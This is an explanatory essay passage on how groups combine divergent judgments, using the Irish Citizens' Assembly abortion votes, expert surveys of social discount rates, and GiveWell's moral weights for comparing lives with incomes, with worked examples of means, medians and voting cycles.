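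No single limit won a majority of the 52, and the Assembly never held a second vote on the limit. Neither Laffoy's script nor her speech that morning contained a rule for choosing a limit in that case, though the script gave her a casting vote if the three limits tied. Commentators therefore had to interpret the result themselves. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, summarised the recommendation as abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks. Amnesty International (2017) reported a two-thirds majority for abortion on request "at least in early pregnancy", which is close to what the 52 had in common. SPUC, an anti-abortion group, used the headline *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, which fits the wording about reasons, but only four of the 81 members wanted no time limit.

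### Should the losing side vote again?

The case for letting the 29 help choose the limit is that the law would apply to them and their families too, and that opponents of abortion can still think a late abortion worse than an early one. In the British votes, MPs who lost on 18 weeks went on to vote for 20 and 22. But some people who regard abortion as killing may refuse to endorse any time limit. Others might prefer the Assembly to recommend 22 weeks, hoping the public would then reject the whole reform. The 54 to 27 result for 12 weeks rests on the assumption that none of the 29 thought this way. It would be reversed if 14 of them voted for 22 weeks instead.

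The day before, the Assembly had let the losing side vote again. Ballots 2 and 3 included a "no opinion" box so that members who had wanted to keep Article 40.3.3 would not have to choose how to change it. Only two people used the box on ballot 2, so at least ten of the 12 who had lost the first ballot chose a kind of change on the second. If all 12 voted to replace or amend the article, the other 79 members divided 39 to 38 in favour of repeal, with two giving no opinion. The members who had wanted no change could therefore have decided which change the Assembly recommended. On ballot 4B, by contrast, a member who put a cross under "never" could not also vote for a time limit.

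### Repeal or replace

Ballot 2 caused the angriest argument of the weekend. Many campaigners had called for repeal, but the organisers warned members that its legal effect was uncertain. The barrister Brian Murray had set out three possibilities. The courts might leave abortion law entirely to parliament, which he thought most likely. They might revive an unwritten right to life of the unborn from before 1983, or find that the woman's rights to privacy and autonomy prevailed in many circumstances. Members who wanted to put parliament's power beyond doubt therefore had a reason to vote for "replace or amend", as did members who wanted the constitution to keep restricting abortion.

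After the result, one member told the meeting that 13 others were concerned that Murray's paper had been emphasised just before the vote without any competing opinion. The member asked whether a break for reflection would have changed the outcome. A man called Frank replied that it was "a farce" to claim that anyone had misled them, and another member complained of lobbying. Someone who had voted to replace the article to give parliament a firmer mandate now worried that they had made the wrong choice. Laffoy reviewed what she had said, found nothing misleading in it and refused to repeat the ballot.

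Carolan attributes some of the confusion to the sequential form of the voting. He argues that the later votes for liberal laws show that the majority chose replacement to remove doubt about parliament's power to legislate. This explains the 51 votes in ballot 3 well, but it cannot explain all 50 in ballot 2, some of which probably came from members who wanted the constitution to keep protecting the unborn.

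Ballot 2 also grouped two of the three options. It set plain repeal against adding a new clause, and ballot 3 then decided whether that clause would give parliament full power or limit it. If all 39 supporters of repeal voted for full power in ballot 3, only 12 of the 51 votes for it came from anyone else. The winning clause could then have been the first choice of about a dozen members, with far more preferring repeal or constitutional limits.

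That clause could still have been the Condorcet winner, but the members never voted directly between it and repeal. That vote would have depended on the 38 members who wanted constitutional limits. Some of them might have preferred plain repeal, because it left a chance that the courts would revive the older right to life.

### From the ballot to the law

The Assembly's report went to a committee of both houses of parliament. The Oireachtas' *Completion of the Examination of the Report and Recommendations* records that in December 2017 the committee rejected, by 17 votes to 4, a proposal to allow abortion without restriction as to reason up to 22 weeks. This had also been a minority position in the Assembly, where 27 of the 81 members favoured a 22-week limit or no limit. The committee recommended 12 weeks instead. Its main conclusion, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth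 Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017), was that Article 40.3.3 should be removed from the constitution.

In a referendum on 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to replace the article with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. The new sentence was close to the clause that had won ballot 3. The new Act, which parliament passed in December, permits abortion without a stated reason up to 12 weeks. After that, it permits abortion only if there is a risk to the woman's life or of serious harm to her health, or if the foetus has a condition likely to kill it before birth or within 28 days of birth. Carolan had expected most members of parliament to be less liberal than the Assembly, and on some points they were. The Act has no separate ground for serious abnormalities that are unlikely to be fatal, which 80 per cent of the Assembly's members had supported.

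## How much future people count: averaging experts' discount rates

A government that builds a sea wall pays for it now, but many of the people the wall will protect are not yet born. To compare the cost with the benefit, economists use a social discount rate, which is the percentage by which a benefit to society loses value for each year of delay. At a rate r, a benefit t years away counts for e^(−rt) of what it would count for today, a fraction called the discount factor.

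Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods. In the late 2000s Nicholas Stern, who had led a review of climate economics for the British government, used a central rate of 1.4 per cent, while the American economist William Nordhaus used a long-term rate of 4.5 per cent. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and about $11,000 at Nordhaus's.

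Governments usually take advice on the discount rate from economists, who disagree partly for moral reasons. Future people cannot take part in the decision.

### The ethical part of the rate

The standard way to break down the rate is a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who studied in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = δ + ηg

- δ is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later.
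- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

If consumption grows by 1.6 per cent a year, people will be about five times as rich in a century. With η at 1, an extra dollar will be worth about a fifth as much to them as to people today. Someone who thinks that everybody's welfare counts equally can accept this reason for discounting. Pure time preference is harder to accept, because it makes the same pain count for less if it happens later.

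Ramsey and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod thought pure time preference should be zero. Others think a zero rate would require the present generation to sacrifice too much, since there is no obvious limit to how many people its savings might benefit. Some also think it is permissible for people to give more weight to those close to them.

### The experts' answers

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists for their views on each part of the formula. In 2014 they emailed a short questionnaire to 627 authors who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked what an international organisation should assume about the world over more than 100 years. They analysed 197 responses, 180 of which included a figure for pure time preference.

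The most common answer was 0, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent. The table shows how much 100 future deaths count at each rate, if only pure time preference reduces their weight.

| Way of combining the answers | Pure time preference | 100 deaths in 100 years count as | 100 deaths in 200 years count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (plurality) | 0 per cent | 100 deaths today | 100 deaths today |
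| Median | 0.5 per cent | 61 | 37 |
| Mean | 1.1 per cent | 33 | 11 |

The highest answer was 8 per cent, at which one death today outweighs nearly 3,000 deaths a century from now. Answers like this raise the mean but barely affect the median.

In 2014 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, reported a broad consensus for a pure time preference of zero or close to it. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm this, because only 38 per cent of the experts gave an answer between 0 and 0.1 per cent. Zero was the most common answer, but fewer than half of the experts chose it.

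Another difficulty is that combining the answers one term at a time can give a different result from combining each expert's overall rate. The median answers were 0.5 per cent for δ, 1 for η and 1.6 per cent for g, which give an overall rate of 2.1 per cent. But if the formula is applied to each expert's own answers first, the median of the results is 3 per cent. This can happen because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. Suppose three experts put pure time preference at 0, 0 and 2 per cent, and the growth term ηg at 1, 3 and 1 per cent. The medians are 0 and 1, which add up to 1 per cent, but the experts' totals are 1, 3 and 3 per cent, so the median total is 3 per cent.

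The experts also named an overall rate directly, with a median of 2 per cent. Only 36 of them recommended the rate that the formula gives for their own answers. Some said they departed from it because growth is uncertain or because natural goods will become scarcer. Under the formula, a pure time preference one percentage point higher raises the overall rate by a full point, but the overall rates recommended by experts with such a preference were only about a third of a point higher on average.

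### Why people can agree on 2 per cent

The experts recommended overall rates from 0 to 10 per cent. But Drupp and colleagues also asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and 77 per cent gave a range that included 2 per cent. No other rate was acceptable to as many. Stern's 1.4 per cent fell within the ranges of 58 per cent of the experts, and Nordhaus's 4.5 per cent within those of 31 per cent.

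Counting acceptable ranges is a form of approval voting, in which the option acceptable to the most people wins. It can reveal agreement that is not apparent from experts' best guesses. For example, three experts might recommend 1, 2 and 4 per cent but accept anything from 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 6 per cent respectively. All three would accept 2 per cent. If every pair of ranges overlaps, at least one rate is acceptable to everybody. No rate was acceptable to all the real experts, because some had a minimum above other people's maximum.

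The survey asked for acceptable ranges only for the overall rate, so this agreement does not cover pure time preference. Two people can reach the same overall rate from different moral views. If growth is 1.6 per cent, someone with a δ of 0 and an η of 1.25 gets 2 per cent, and so does someone with a δ of 1.2 per cent and an η of 0.5. If growth stops, their rates become 0 and 1.2 per cent, so the first person gives full weight to harm a century away while the second gives it 30 per cent.

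Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers with expertise in discounting. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 91 per cent of the philosophers were comfortable with a 2 per cent discount rate, compared with 77 per cent of the economists. But the sample of philosophers was very small. The researchers found 46 suitable philosophers, of whom 29 replied, and almost half of those gave no overall rate. If no more than 16 answered the question about acceptable rates, the 91 per cent must be ten people out of eleven.

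The philosophers who gave no rate may also have been the most opposed to settling the matter with a single number. In their written comments, philosophers were generally reluctant to reduce climate policy to a few economic parameters. One argued that people alive today have a duty not to harm future generations, so the rate should be very low. Another thought it permissible, and sometimes required, to give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us".

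The US government was then revising its guidance on discounting. Ben Groom, one of the four researchers, said in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that the paper would help build consensus for the new version. The Office of Management and Budget adopted a rate of 2 per cent that November, but based it on returns on government bonds rather than a survey of experts. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the earlier guidance, which used rates of 3 and 7 per cent.

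### Averaging rates or averaging factors

The mean of the Irish Assembly's answers depended on whether an analyst measured abortion limits in weeks or by the share of women each limit covered. Discounting has the same problem, because a group can average either its members' discount rates or their discount factors.

Suppose three people favour rates of pure time preference of 0, 0.5 and 2.8 per cent respectively. Their mean rate is 1.1 per cent, the same as in the survey. The table shows the result of averaging their discount factors instead.

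| Years ahead | Factor at 0 per cent | Factor at 0.5 per cent | Factor at 2.8 per cent | Mean factor | Rate that gives this factor | Factor at the mean rate of 1.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.779 | 0.247 | 0.675 | 0.79 per cent | 0.577 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.061 | 0.556 | 0.59 per cent | 0.333 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.004 | 0.457 | 0.39 per cent | 0.111 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.361 | 0.20 per cent | 0.004 |

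The group's rate falls over time even though each member's rate is constant, because the impatient member's factor soon shrinks to almost nothing and the patient members then determine the average. At 200 years, the member with a 0 per cent rate contributes 73 per cent of the total. The mean factor can never fall below one third, so the group will give harm in 10,000 years at least a third of full weight.

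The median avoids this problem. A higher rate always means a lower factor, so the person with the middle rate also has the middle factor. That person favours 0.5 per cent for every time horizon.

### Weitzman's survey

The economist Martin Weitzman made averaging discount factors influential with *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He collected opinions by email from 2,160 economists on which real interest rate governments should use for projects against climate change. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent, with a mean of about 4 and a median of 3. He used them to argue that the effective social discount rate should fall over time, even if every individual believes in a constant one.

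The experts' answers appeared to follow a gamma distribution, a standard curve with a peak at low values and a long tail to the right. This gives a simple formula for the average discount factor. In *Positively gamma discounting*, Freeman and Groom (2014) fitted the curve to the positive answers and obtained a rate of 4 per cent for the first year, 2.41 per cent over 100 years and 1.27 per cent over 400 years. At these rates, $1 million of damage in a century counts as about $90,000 today, compared with about $18,000 at a constant 4 per cent.

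The gamma curve covers only positive rates, and this restriction matters. At −3 per cent, the discount factor grows every year. If one of the 2,160 economists gave that answer and the group averaged everyone's raw factors, the average after 256 years would be above 1 even if all the other factors were zero. One person could then make the group count distant damage for more than the same damage today.

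*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the long-run result as "a dictatorship of the patient" but also offers a defence, which is that people with a high discount rate have almost no interest in the distant future, so the method gives more say to those who do. This defence works better for preferences than for moral judgments. A person who favours a 2.8 per cent rate may care a lot about how much the present generation has to give up, and is making a claim about what it owes people in 2200, not expressing a lack of interest in them.

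### Uncertainty about a fact, or moral disagreement?

Averaging discount factors makes sense for someone who is unsure about a fact. If the right rate is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 2.8 per cent, the expected weight of a future harm is the mean of the three factors. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Discounting by committee*, explain that Weitzman treated the economists' answers as uncertain estimates of a true underlying rate. They object that the answers mixed moral views with predictions about growth. Someone who says 0 and someone who says 2.8 per cent on moral grounds may both be sure of their views. Averaging their factors is then a compromise, which needs a different justification.

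Freeman and Groom show that the factual reading causes trouble for Weitzman's result too. Suppose the economists were forecasting future interest rates. Their errors would partly cancel out, so a planner who had all 2,160 forecasts should be much less uncertain than a typical economist. If the n forecasts are independent and unbiased, with a mean of r̄ and an error variance of σ², the rate for a period of H years is

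R(H) = r̄ − σ²H/(2n)

When the number of experts is large, the discount rate hardly declines over time. Real forecasters share data and methods, so their errors are not independent. But even if the whole survey were only as informative as 12 independent experts, the 400-year rate would still be 72 per cent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 per cent under Weitzman's method. Weitzman's lower rate triples the estimated cost to society of emitting a ton of carbon.

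The steep decline therefore depends on treating the experts' answers as moral judgments, and the argument from uncertainty fails for moral judgments. Freeman and Groom say that one can still defend the method in this case, but that it remains contentious. One defence is to imagine the experts trading in a market, where the impatient buy more consumption now and the patient buy more for later. Each expert's discount factor is then weighted in proportion to their wealth multiplied by their pure time preference. To get Weitzman's equal weights, an expert at 0.5 per cent would need 5.6 times the wealth of one at 2.8 per cent. It is hard to see why a moral compromise should depend on that assumption about wealth. Freeman and Groom also point out that majority voting and some other plausible rules would select the median.

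The later survey, by Drupp and colleagues, suggests that many experts consider both facts and ethics. Eighty per cent of respondents thought the overall rate should depend on both forecasts of financial returns and justice towards future generations. A planner could therefore combine the forecasts in one way and the moral judgments in another, if the survey asks about them separately.

### Groups that reverse their own plans

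A discount rate that falls with distance in time can lead a group to abandon its own plans. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose the option with the higher total welfare. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. They can each have 10 units of welfare today or 15 tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 now.

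If both options are one day further away, the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the couple plan to wait for the 15. But when the 10 becomes available, they will take it. Neither has changed their mind, and neither would reverse a plan if choosing alone.

The same happens to the three people who average their factors. Suppose an investment would reduce welfare by 100 units in the year 100 and raise it by 101 units a year later. Today, the group discounts that year at only 0.28 per cent, because the patient members' factors make up most of the average by then, so it approves the investment. When the year 100 arrives, a committee with the same three views discounts the coming year at about 1.1 per cent and cancels the investment.

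Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem goes well beyond adding up welfare. If members have different time preferences, any consistent method that respects unanimous preferences must follow the preferences of a single member. In a laboratory experiment, they also asked people to choose on behalf of others with different discount rates. Three quarters of the choosers favoured the present as Constantine and Patience did, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

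The theorem assumes that the group judges the future the same way whenever it meets. The group could avoid the reversal by keeping the weights from its original plan. In the year 100, the member at 2.8 per cent would then have about a sixteenth as much say as the member at 0 per cent. Millner and Heal think the theorem's assumption is too strong for a group such as a family, but plausible for a series of committees with different members. A new committee would understandably refuse to give one of its members a sixteenth of a vote because of a calculation made a century earlier.

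### Deciding by vote

Majority voting does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose the three people choose between plans that produce different amounts of welfare at three dates.

| Plan | Now | In 100 years | In 200 years | Value at 0 per cent | Value at 0.5 per cent | Value at 2.8 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.07 | 0.61 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 5.21 | 3.02 |
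| C | 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 5.05 | 1.04 |

The people at 0 and 0.5 per cent prefer A to B. Those at 0.5 and 2.8 per cent prefer B to C, and those at 0 and 2.8 per cent prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, even though the three people differ only in their discount rates. It can arise because each plan can move welfare between several dates at once, so the plans can't be placed along a single line as the rates can. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles are hard to avoid when people vote on whole plans.

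Millner and Heal get a different result by having a committee meet in every period and vote only on how much of a public fund to spend now. Its members know that later committees will vote too. This makes their preferences over current spending single-peaked, so the median member's choice wins each time. The group ends up following that member's ideal plan throughout.

Suppose the fund contains $1 billion and η is 1. Each member then wants to spend a share of the fund each year equal to their rate of pure time preference. The member at 0.5 per cent wants to spend $5 million in the first year, and the member at 2.8 per cent wants to spend $28 million. Someone with a rate just above zero wants to spend almost nothing, which is the extreme sacrifice that critics of a zero rate worry about. When the members vote, they choose $5 million.

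If a committee adds up its members' welfare, weighted so that all members count equally when spending is constant, it would spend $11 million, or 1.1 per cent of the fund. It would like later committees to spend a smaller share, but it cannot bind them. Each later committee faces the same choice and also spends 1.1 per cent, so it saves less than earlier committees wanted.

Millner and Heal use the survey by Drupp and colleagues to find that voting would produce a rate of pure time preference of about 0.5 per cent, while committees that added up welfare would behave as if their rate were 1.15 per cent. When η is 1, voting does better even by the measure those committees try to maximise. When η is higher, voting still does better if the fund's return is below about 2 per cent, but adding up welfare can do better at higher returns. A majority of members prefer the outcome of voting, whatever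 weights the committee uses to add up their welfare.

The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone shares the same η, although the economists' answers ranged from 0 to 5, and that the spread of views on pure time preference never changes. If the median member of a later committee favoured a rate of 1 per cent instead of 0.5, that committee would spend twice as large a share of the fund.

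## Means and medians of moral weights: how GiveWell compares lives and incomes

GiveWell is an American non-profit that researches charities and advises donors on where their money will help people most. It had more than 30,000 donors in 2025 and planned to grant at least $500 million in 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). Some of the programmes it compares prevent children from dying of malaria, while others give cash to very poor households. To rank them, GiveWell has to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a life. Its staff and the people it tries to help have given very different answers.

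GiveWell compares lives and incomes using what it calls moral weights. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption (roughly what they live on) for a year. According to GiveWell (2025), preventing a death is worth 84 units for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old, and 12 for someone over 80.

### The staff median

In its early years, GiveWell preferred to leave such judgments to donors. By 2017 it was asking its employees for moral weights, which GiveWell (2017) explained were based on their personal values. Any employee could submit a set. Some considered life expectancy or how much grief a death causes depending on the age of the person who dies, and some looked up the figures that governments use.

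In August 2019 the staff medians were about 47 doublings of consumption for the death of a child under five and 85 for the death of anyone older. GiveWell calculated each charity's cost-effectiveness with each employee's weights and then took the median of the results, rather than putting these two medians into its model (GiveWell, 2020).

GiveWell gave up this method for several reasons. Its staff was small, had no special ability to make moral judgments, and knew little about recipients' lives. Some employees had put much more effort into their answers than others. The weights could also jump when employees joined or left, so charities could not predict them.

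### What people in Kenya and Ghana answered

In 2019 GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask people living in extreme poverty how they compare lives and incomes. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, report a sample of 1,820 adults in four regions of Kenya and Ghana, fewer than half of whom could read and write.

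Interviewers first described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. They asked how much the respondent would pay for the medicine, in instalments. The average for a child under five was about $204. Preventing one death takes 200 such purchases, which values a life at about $40,800. IDinsight divided that by $286, a typical recipient's yearly consumption, to get a weight of 143 doublings.

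Respondents then chose between programmes as if they were deciding for their community. One programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another might save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. If a respondent kept choosing the extra life, interviewers raised the number of cash transfers, eventually to 10,000, or $10 million.

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) compares the results with the staff's weights.

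| Source | Child under 5 | Person aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |

The respondents valued lives more highly than the staff did, and they prioritized young children over older people, the reverse of the staff's ordering. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* averages the two methods and values a young child's life at 4.9 times the staff median. GiveWell had thought that people might prefer to save adults, who earn money and care for others.

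There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Only 34 per cent of respondents knew at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. Respondents were willing to pay more for a larger reduction in risk, but not proportionally more. Answers to a separate set of questions about age implied a negative value for people over 40, meaning that saving them would make the community worse off. IDinsight doubted that this reflected what respondents thought.

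The answers of people who refused to trade were the hardest to combine. In the choice between programmes, 38 per cent always saved the extra child, however much cash the other programme offered, 8 per cent always chose the cash, and 54 per cent switched at some point. The weight of 318 comes from a statistical model that assumes everyone has the same preferences, although 52 per cent refused to trade in Ghana and only 24 per cent in Kenya. Separate estimates give a weight of about 702 for Ghana and about 51 for Kenya, which is close to the staff's 47. The margins of error are too wide for either estimate to be very informative on its own.

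Using a median would have removed the need for the model but would not have solved the problem, because the median respondent in Ghana refused every offer, which makes the median there "no amount of cash". In the two countries together, the median respondent did switch, at a value above $30,000 per life, or more than 105 doublings. About half of those who switched did so at $30,000 or less, and adding the 8 per cent who always chose cash puts only about 35 per cent of the sample at or below that value.

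### The weights since 2019

After the survey, GiveWell set both weights at 100. It said the survey and other arguments had determined the direction of the change, and that it had chosen round numbers to show how imprecise the weights were. The midpoints between the staff's weights and the willingness-to-pay results are 95 for young children and 101.5 for everyone else, but GiveWell did not present 100 as an average.

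In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors whose lives they would save at different ages. It then blended three sets of age weights:

- 60 per cent for the donors' answers;
- 30 per cent for years of life lost, a standard health measure that counts how long each person would otherwise have lived;
- 10 per cent for the 2018 weights of one employee, James Snowden.

GiveWell left the answers from Kenya and Ghana out of the blend because it found them too erratic from one age to the next, with seven- and eight-year-olds valued far above six- and nine-year-olds. It used years of life lost instead because its overall pattern was similar.

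The blend also determined only how the weights vary with age. GiveWell did not ask the donors to compare lives with income. It scaled the results so that the weights for malaria deaths under and over the age of five, 116.9 and 83.1, still averaged 100. The survey therefore mainly influenced the increase from 47 to 100 in the weight for a young child, which GiveWell did not derive from a formula.

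GiveWell calls its present approach unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a grant of $299,083 to test better ways of asking people about their preferences. The new methods did not make people's answers more consistent. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. IDinsight recommended keeping the willingness-to-pay questions from 2019. In November 2025, the Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2025) reported that GiveWell was reconsidering its framework, and proposed comparing outcomes by their effect on people's wellbeing instead. The weights on GiveWell's page, last updated in July 2025, are still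 based on the 2020 blend.

### Doublings per life, or lives per doubling

Suppose three people value a life at 10, 100 and 1,000 doublings of income. The mean is 1,110/3 = 370 doublings per life. If they instead state how many lives a doubling is worth, the same views become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The mean of these is 0.037 lives per doubling, or about 27 doublings per life (1/0.037).

| Rule | Averaging doublings per life | Averaging lives per doubling, then converting |
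|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 370 | 27 |
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 100 |

The arithmetic mean changes with the unit because the largest number dominates the sum. The person who values life most supplies 90 per cent of the total in the first version, and the person who values it least supplies 90 per cent in the second. Neither unit is more natural, so an arbitrary choice determines whose view prevails. The same problem arose with discount rates and discount factors in the last section.

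The median avoids this problem here too when the number of people is odd. With an even number, the usual practice is to average the two middle answers, which brings the problem back on a smaller scale. If those answers are 50 and 200 doublings per life, their mean is 125, but averaging them as lives per doubling gives 0.0125, or 80 doublings per life.

The geometric mean multiplies the N answers together and takes the Nth root. It gives the same result in both units because the reciprocal of a product is the product of the reciprocals. It is still sensitive to extreme answers. If the third person had said 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the geometric mean would have risen from 100 to 1,000. It also fails if anyone thinks a life is worth more than any number of doublings, because one infinite answer makes the result infinite. More than a third of the people surveyed answered this way.

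Whether the unit matters in practice depends on which programmes are being compared. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 could either double the consumption of 15 people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Anyone who values a life at more than 7.5 doublings would prefer preventing malaria, so all three people agree. But a programme that raised incomes six times as efficiently as cash would produce 90 doublings, which would raise the threshold to 45. A weight of 27 would then favour the income programme, while a weight of 370 would favour preventing malaria.

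### Medians taken one item at a time

The median has its own problem when each person gives several related numbers. Suppose three advisers each divide 100 per cent of importance among three goals.

| Adviser | Saving lives | Reducing illness | Raising incomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

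The medians add up to only 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 gives every goal a weight of one third, but no adviser thinks the goals are equally important. The arithmetic means are also one third each, though they add up to 1 without correction because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The three advisers' rankings also form a majority cycle, in which two advisers put lives above illness, two put illness above incomes, and two put incomes above lives.

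GiveWell's old method had the same problem as the discounting survey: the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose three employees submit these weights, and a charity's programme prevents one death in each age group.

| Employee | Child under 5 | Older person | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Cara | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Median | 50 | 40 | 110 |

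The charity scores 110 because GiveWell took the median of the results. If the charity split into two, one for each age group, they would score 50 and 40, or 90 together, for the same work. Taking the median of the weights first would give 90 in both cases, but the median weight would still be higher for a child's death than for an older person's, even though Ana and Ben both think the older person's death matters more.

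One remedy is to use the complete set of weights of a single person near the middle, so that the result is a view somebody holds. GiveWell did this in 2020 for the staff's part of the blend, using Snowden's weights because they were near the median and covered every age group.

### The case for the median

In February 1907 the statistician Francis Galton wrote to *Nature* about juries setting damages and committees agreeing on sums of money. He argued that every member should have equal authority, according to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Its chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his complaint that an average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". The median gives each member the same power however extreme their figure is. In a later letter, Galton (1907) repeated his main point that a majority of the voters already opposes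 every estimate except the median. If the three people above adopted 370 doublings, for example, two of them would think it too high.

Galton also tried the median on guesses from a competition to estimate the weight of an ox after it had been slaughtered and dressed. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The mean was slightly closer, at 1,197. These guesses could be checked against a true weight, but GiveWell does not believe that moral weights have an objectively right answer, so the case for using their median has to rest on the majority argument.

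A second argument for the median is Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem that people with single-peaked views cannot gain by exaggerating when the group adopts the median. Somebody who favours 1,000 when the median is 100 is above the middle, so claiming 10,000 does not change the median. They can move it only by giving a figure below 100, which would push it further from 1,000. Somebody whose preferred figure is the median already has the result they want.

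Moulin also worked out under which other rules nobody can gain by lying. If such a rule uses only people's favourite figures, treats everyone alike and never picks a figure above or below everybody's favourite, it must be a median of the N real answers and N − 1 fixed answers chosen in advance. With three people and two fixed answers of 100, for instance, the result is 100 unless the three people's answers are all above 100 or all below it. An organisation that wants stable weights, as GiveWell does, could set some of the fixed answers at last year's figure.

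The theorem covers only people who care about the group's figure itself. GiveWell's employees might care more about which charities get the money. In the table above, Ana thinks an older person's death matters more than a child's, but the medians are 50 for the child and 40 for the older person. If she lowers her figure for a child from 50 to 30, the median for a child also falls to 30, and the medians then match her ranking.

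### The case against the median

The median doesn't depend on how far the minority's values are from the middle. If 51 people value a life at 50 doublings and 49 value it at 500, the median is 50, and it would still be 50 if the 49 had said 51. If a group always uses the median, the same 49 people could lose every decision of this kind for years.

Most of the people interviewed in Ghana would not trade a child's life for cash, and many of them explained that life has a value money cannot match. Because they were the majority, Galton's word "crank" describes them poorly, though it suits a juror who names an absurd sum. Treating their answers as outliers means rejecting a moral view, which a statistical rule cannot justify by itself.

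A weighted median would also have made GiveWell's blend pointless, because the donors' figure had 60 per cent of the weight and so would always have been the median, whatever the age group. With a weighted mean, changing the donors' figure by ten units moves the result by six, and the same change to the other two sources' figures moves it by three and one respectively. A group that wants every source to have some influence therefore has a reason to prefer a mean, provided it can defend its choice of unit.

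### GiveWell's reasons for its blend

GiveWell gave the donors most of the weight mainly because it found their pattern of age weights the most plausible. Unlike the other two sources, the donors distinguished between deaths just after birth and deaths at age one. They also valued people between about 10 and 60 slightly more than they would have based on remaining years alone, which made sense to GiveWell because people of that age often have dependants.

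These are reasonable arguments, but they mean that GiveWell's staff had much more influence than the 10 per cent the formula gave them. The staff judged which pattern looked right and weighted the sources accordingly. They also decided that the very high values in the survey were not helpful for allocating money. GiveWell argued that if those values were correct, governments in poor countries should be acting very differently. That is a fair reason for caution, though it would count equally against any moral view that most governments ignore.

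The donors were an odd choice as the main source for other reasons too. GiveWell admits that they know little about recipients' lives, and the vast majority of those it surveyed were men. It thought this mattered less for comparing lives at different ages than for comparing health with income, which it did not ask them about. It also wanted donors to know what they were paying for.

### Does a private adviser need the same justification as a state?

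Nobody has to accept GiveWell's weights, unlike an abortion law, which applies even to people who voted against it. Donors can give elsewhere or enter their own ratio of lives to income in GiveWell's online tool, which recalculates the cost-effectiveness of its top charities. It is therefore more important for GiveWell to explain its weights honestly to donors than to let them vote on the weights.

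Donors who want a second opinion on GiveWell's moral weights may find one that is partly based on them. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* gives equal weight to three approaches, one of which is to defer to GiveWell and another large funder, Open Philanthropy.

Recipients cannot opt out in the same way. A family that would rather have cash cannot exchange a malaria programme for it. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* summarises the concern as "Prioritisation is power." But a donor giving away her own money does not normally need the recipients' permission to choose one good cause over another.

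GiveWell has a reason to listen to recipients even if they have no right to decide, because it aims to help people as much as possible. Someone who lives on a dollar a day knows far more than an analyst about what a second dollar would change. That is a strong reason to trust recipients' answers about the benefits of income, but a weaker reason to adopt their belief that life is sacred, which an employee may reject without being wrong about any fact. GiveWell drew much the same distinction when it asked how far to defer to the survey.

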